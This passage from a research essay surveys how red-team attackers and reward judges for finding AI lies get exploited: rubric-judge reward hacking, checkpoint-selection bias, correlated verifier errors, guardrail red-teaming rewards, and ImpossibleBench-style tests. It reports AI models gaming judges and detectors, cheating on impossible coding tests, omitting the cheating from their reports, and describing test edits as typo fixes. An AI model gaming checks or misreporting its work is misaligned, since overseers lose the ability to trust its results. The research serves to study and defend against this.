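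Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used a more sensitive measure in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a model to answer medical and science questions, with a language model judge checking each answer against a list of criteria. Three stronger models from different developers graded the same answers but never affected the reward. Every 25 training steps, the researchers counted how many of the criteria newly credited by the training judge were rejected by all three outside models.

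With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% on the medical questions and from 63% to 75% on the science questions. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The outside models' score peaked midway through training with GPT-4o-mini, but GPT-4o-mini's own score was still at or near its highest when training ended, so a developer who watched only the training score would have had no reason to stop. Mahmoud and colleagues trained only one model per setting, so we can't tell how much these figures would vary between runs.

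The same measure would work for an attacker. A developer could check only the flags on kinds of prompt that are new since the last check, so that older, real finds don't hide a recent shift towards false ones.

### How a verifier loses its independence

Developers save copies of the attacker during training, called checkpoints, and usually keep the best. If they use the verifier to choose, its score for the chosen checkpoint will be too high. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good, and in the long run the verifier would confirm 50% of the flags from each. If it checks 100 flags from each, the highest of the ten scores will average about 58%. With a hundred equally good checkpoints, the highest score will average more than 62%.

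*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) shows roughly how large this effect can be. Picking the highest-scoring checkpoints, rather than those at a fixed point in training, raised average scores by 1.7 to 2 points. Some of that gain may be real, since some checkpoints are better than others. One experiment in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) avoids the problem by settling every choice before the final test, which uses different questions.

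New questions remove luck, but not the verifier's systematic errors. If several attackers have learned to exploit the judge in different ways, the attacker the verifier rates highest may be the one whose false positives also fool the verifier.

Reusing a verifier over many rounds has a similar effect, even if the attacker never has access to its verdicts. Developers adjust the reward, retrain the judge or change the penalty, and keep whatever improves the verifier's score. Over time they select for attackers that satisfy the verifier, much as Wahi's judge came to fit the examples he had tuned it on. If they also retrain the judge on the verifier's corrections, they pass the verifier's mistakes into the reward. *NS-Copilot* (2026) describes a system for analysing neuroscience data that used a validation score to guide model selection and retries. To get an unbiased result, the researchers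 switched both off and tested on data that no part of the run had used. A developer searching for lies could likewise reserve one verifier for the final test and use others for day-to-day monitoring.

A verifier also loses its independence if it makes the same mistakes as the judge. If the verifier in the table also flagged 60% of honest replies to misleading prompts, it would flag 36% of all replies at β = 0.1, compared with the judge's 37%. The gap would shrink from 3 points to 1 while the target lied half as often, and the search would look like a success.

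A larger model from the same family may well share the original judge's errors, but, as with ensembles, using a model from a different developer may not help much. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation between two judges' errors was about 0.44 when they came from the same family and 0.39 when they didn't. The three most strongly correlated pairs all came from different families.

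A verifier may also share the target's errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same provider, because a judge accepts a wrong answer that it would also have given. A verifier like this would accept some false statements as true, which would widen the gap even if the training judge had been right about them.

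A verifier can also make mistakes because it uses the same faulty definition as the judge. Mahmoud and colleagues had their three outside models compare the final model's answers with the untrained model's, in the medical run with the more accurate judge. The outside models rated the trained model's answer better on 85.8% of prompts when they used the training criteria, but rated the untrained model's answer better on 78.4% when they did not. Training had made the answers more complete, which the criteria rewarded, but also longer and less accurate. Even a very capable lie verifier would confirm the vampire story as a lie if it applied the judge's rule, for instance that a reply is deceptive if it contradicts known facts. It would need to check separately whether the target meant the claim sincerely.

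### A guardrail test at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia

*Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, by researchers at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, describes several protections for an attacker's reward. The target was a financial-services guardrail, a set of filters that screen a chatbot's inputs and replies for policy violations. The judges were looking for violations rather than lies.

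In each round, the attacker writes 12 attacks for each of four goals. The judge gives the target's response a compliance score between 0 and 1, and a score below 0.25 counts as a successful attack. The reward is 1 minus the score. Training then compares each attack only with others for the same goal:

advantage = (reward − group average) / (group standard deviation + 0.1)

Attacks with a positive advantage become more likely. If one attack out of 12 earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, its advantage is about 2.4. If six earn 1, each of those six has an advantage of about 0.8. A single false win on a hard goal therefore has roughly three times the influence of each win on an easier one, as in the maths experiment by Lyu and colleagues. When all the attacks score about the same, the added 0.1 limits the effect of the small differences between them. Li and colleagues' pairwise training had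 no such limit.

An attempt gets zero reward if the target returns an empty response or the judge's output is unreadable. The researchers also remove such attempts from the training batch, because the zeros would distort the comparison. For example, if eight attacks earned 0.3 and four measurements failed, counting the failures as zeros would give all eight an advantage of about 0.4, even though none had done better than the others.

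One task tests a detector of personal information. The attacker earns a reward only if it includes a particular value, such as a name or phone number, and the detector misses it. The value must be present because the detector is right to find nothing if the attack leaves it out. The equivalent check in a search for lies would confirm that the conversation contains the fact that the target is supposed to have misstated.

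The researchers compared several ways of making this check on 800 attacker-generated cases. When the value was absent, an older language-model check wrongly reported it as present 13.5% of the time. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 made this error 3% of the time, and Jev, a decision model, made it 2.5% of the time.

The reward also has a veto for violations other than the one the attacker was seeking. In the paper's made-up example, the goal is a chocolate cake recipe, but the reply gives out a person's contact details, which breaks a privacy rule without achieving the goal. The monitor in OpenAI's scheming test made a similar mistake when it flagged behaviour that was suspicious in some other way.

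The veto isn't an independent check because it depends on the language-model judge's own explanation of what went wrong. The researchers found 274 responses that Opus had scored as successful attacks even though its explanations suggested that the violation might not be the one specified in the goal. One author compared each response with the goal and confirmed that all of them were false wins. False wins could affect which goals the attacker gets next, because the system introduces vaguer goals as successes accumulate.

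The researchers then tested other models as possible replacements for Opus. The first three columns of figures compare each model's verdicts with Opus's on recorded attacks, and the last shows how many of the 274 false wins it rejected.

| Judge | Agreement with Opus | Precision | Share of Opus's successes also flagged | False wins rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 80.3% | 98.9% | 66.5% | 223 of 274 (81%) |
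| Laya, before training | 52.7% | 26.3% | 66.5% | not tested |
| Laya, trained on Opus's verdicts | 92.3% | 80.7% | 84.0% | not tested |
| CLM-8B | 69.3% | 66.8% | 90.0% | not tested |

Jev's result on the false wins is encouraging because Jev rejected only about a third of all the successes Opus had credited, so it wasn't catching false wins simply by rejecting most things. Nobody checked how many of the rejected successes were genuine, so we don't know how many real successes Jev would miss. The 274 false wins may also be easier to catch than average, because they were identified from Opus's own explanations. A false win with a convincing explanation would not have been included.

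Jev may not be independent of language-model judges, either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, it was the decision model whose confident errors language models nearly always repeated, although that study was about scoring answers against criteria and didn't include Opus.

Laya's 92.3% agreement with Opus is less impressive than it looks. The published figures imply that Opus scored about 21% of Laya's test cases as successes, compared with about 57% of Jev's. A judge that never flagged anything would have agreed with Opus on about 79% of Laya's cases. Laya also learned from Opus's verdicts, so it may have learned to count the same false wins. The attacks in its test set were new, but they could come from the same training runs as the ones it learned from.

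All these comparisons used examples the researchers had already collected. The researchers say the comparisons don't show what would happen if another judge supplied the reward. Jev accepted 51 of the 274 false wins, and an attacker trained against Jev might learn to produce more like those 51.

### NVIDIA's general-purpose attacker

In NVIDIA's *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, the evaluator was independent for only part of the results. The attacker, Qwen3-8B, trained on 15 goals, most of them types of offensive content. Qwen3-235B wrote the training judge's scoring guides, and also used them to choose the best checkpoints and to score the final test on those 15 goals. The success rate it measured rose from 34% before training to 85% for the selected checkpoint. Qwen3-235B never supplied the reward directly, but it wasn't held out, because it had chosen the checkpoint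 and used the training judge's definition of success. It also came from the same model family as the attacker.

The researchers tested the attacker on six new goals using detectors from garak, an open-source tool for finding security weaknesses in language models. They had not used these detectors to compute the reward or choose the checkpoint. The measured success rate rose from 20.9% before training to 29.4% afterwards. A checkpoint trained against a different target reached 37.8%, but choosing it for that score would mean using the detectors for selection, so they would no longer be a held-out test.

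The difference between a gain of 51 points on one test and 8.5 on the other suggests exploitation, though the new goals may have been harder. The training goals also came from garak, so running its detectors on the attacks for those goals would have allowed a fairer comparison. The researchers also found that performance on the training goals was best after three passes through the training data, while success on some new goals peaked earlier. They suggest that the attacker had become too specialised in its training goals, but learning to exploit the judge could produce the same pattern.

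The detectors were independent but not very accurate. The malware detector checked only whether the reply contained code, and it missed some Python code and could not recognise PowerShell code at all. For some of the new goals, the success rate was zero because the attack prompts no longer matched what the detector checked for. The researchers did not run a human evaluation, which they say would have needed specialists.

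In earlier experiments, the researchers used garak detectors as the reward, and the attackers sometimes exploited them. One attacker learned to ask vaguely for a script, because the detector counted any code in the reply as malware. This weakness matters less when the detector is used only as a final test, because the attacker hasn't been trained to exploit it. The researchers saw no significant exploitation in the later runs, but they based this on the examples they read and don't report a count.

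Three of the six new goals were to make the target write code that relied on nonexistent software packages. The made-up package names were the closest the experiment came to false statements, and one can check them against a list of published packages. This check can't show whether the target knew it had made up a name.

### Lies that a record can contradict

Developers can get closer to detecting a lie by setting up the situation themselves. ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks, includes tests that no correct program can pass, so a model that passes must have cheated. The developer can then ask the model what it did. If it denies cheating, its answer is false, and ignorance is an unlikely explanation because it cheated earlier in the same conversation.

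In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) tried this with three of Anthropic's Claude models. Sonnet 5.5 cheated in 39 of 180 attempts, Opus 5.5 in 5 of 180 and Haiku 5.5 in 2 of 120. Other runs brought the total to 55 cases of cheating. When asked for a final report, the models admitted what they had done in all 55. By the rule of three, the true rate of denial could still be as high as about 5%.

Sonnet and Opus had not mentioned the cheating in any of their 52 cases before they were asked, mostly because they had written no visible text. Under the traditional definition, a lie requires a statement, so silence isn't a lie. A developer would still want to know about the silence, but should count it separately from lies.

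Ghosh also ran a pilot with a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, that shows why the record of a model's actions isn't enough on its own. A label based only on those actions counted nine runs as falsely reported successes, but in all nine the model had edited a contradictory test and said so in its report. An attacker trained with that label would have been rewarded for nine honest replies.

Some of those reports described the edit as fixing a typo. If a developer asked such a model whether it had cheated, it might sincerely answer no. Asking whether it had changed the tests would leave less room for disagreement about what counts as cheating.

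Other tests use other kinds of records. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) compares an agent's claim of success with the result of grading its work again. Because the original score might be wrong, the system leaves a suspected lie unconfirmed if the work can't be regraded. The paper acknowledges that regrading can show that a claim was false, but not that the agent knew it. *AgentDecept* (2026) also looks for withheld facts and evasive wording. These are harder to verify, because someone has to decide whether the agent had noticed the problem and should have reported it.

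*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) extends the method to documents. A customer-service agent has access to a company policy and a customer's record, which together settle whether the customer is owed something, such as a refund. Before the conversation, the same model answers a neutral question about what the customer is owed. A later denial counts as a lie only if that answer was right. A language model still has to find the false claim, but a program checks that the words quoted by that model appear in the conversation. This should prevent flags on text that makes no claim. Refusing the customer is correct in 48 of the 112 cases, and these cases test whether the judge wrongly flags honest refusals. The neutral question only checks what the agent knows about what the customer is owed, so if the agent mentions a fee that doesn't exist,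 that could still be an honest mistake.

In games, a log can record where everyone was. *QUACK* (2026) checks players' claims in a social-deduction game against such a log, and a human reviewer agreed with 199 of 200 of its results. It gives a separate label to claims that can't be confirmed or refuted from the log. But a false claim can be a mistake rather than a lie, and deceiving other players may be part of the game.

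These methods can identify lies about what a model did, what its documents say or what happened in a logged environment, but not lies about its opinions or motives, because no record of those exists. They also can't determine whether a chatbot that gives the wrong year for a treaty knows the right one.

A trained attacker would also need restrictions. If it could write the whole prompt, it might tell the target to play a character who denies everything, or claim that a manager had approved the change to the tests. The target's denial would then contradict the record without being a lie. Researchers could let the attacker write only the text that puts pressure on the target around a fixed task, reject prompts that alter the facts or ask for role-play, and always ask the final question in the same neutral words.

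Developers could also monitor an attacker's training on a wider range of prompts by mixing in some tasks where answers can be checked against a record. The usual judge would determine the reward throughout, and neither the attacker nor the judge would see the records. If the judge increasingly flagged honest answers on these tasks, developers would have direct evidence that the attacker was exploiting it. They could still miss exploitation that occurred only on open-ended prompts, which have no such record.
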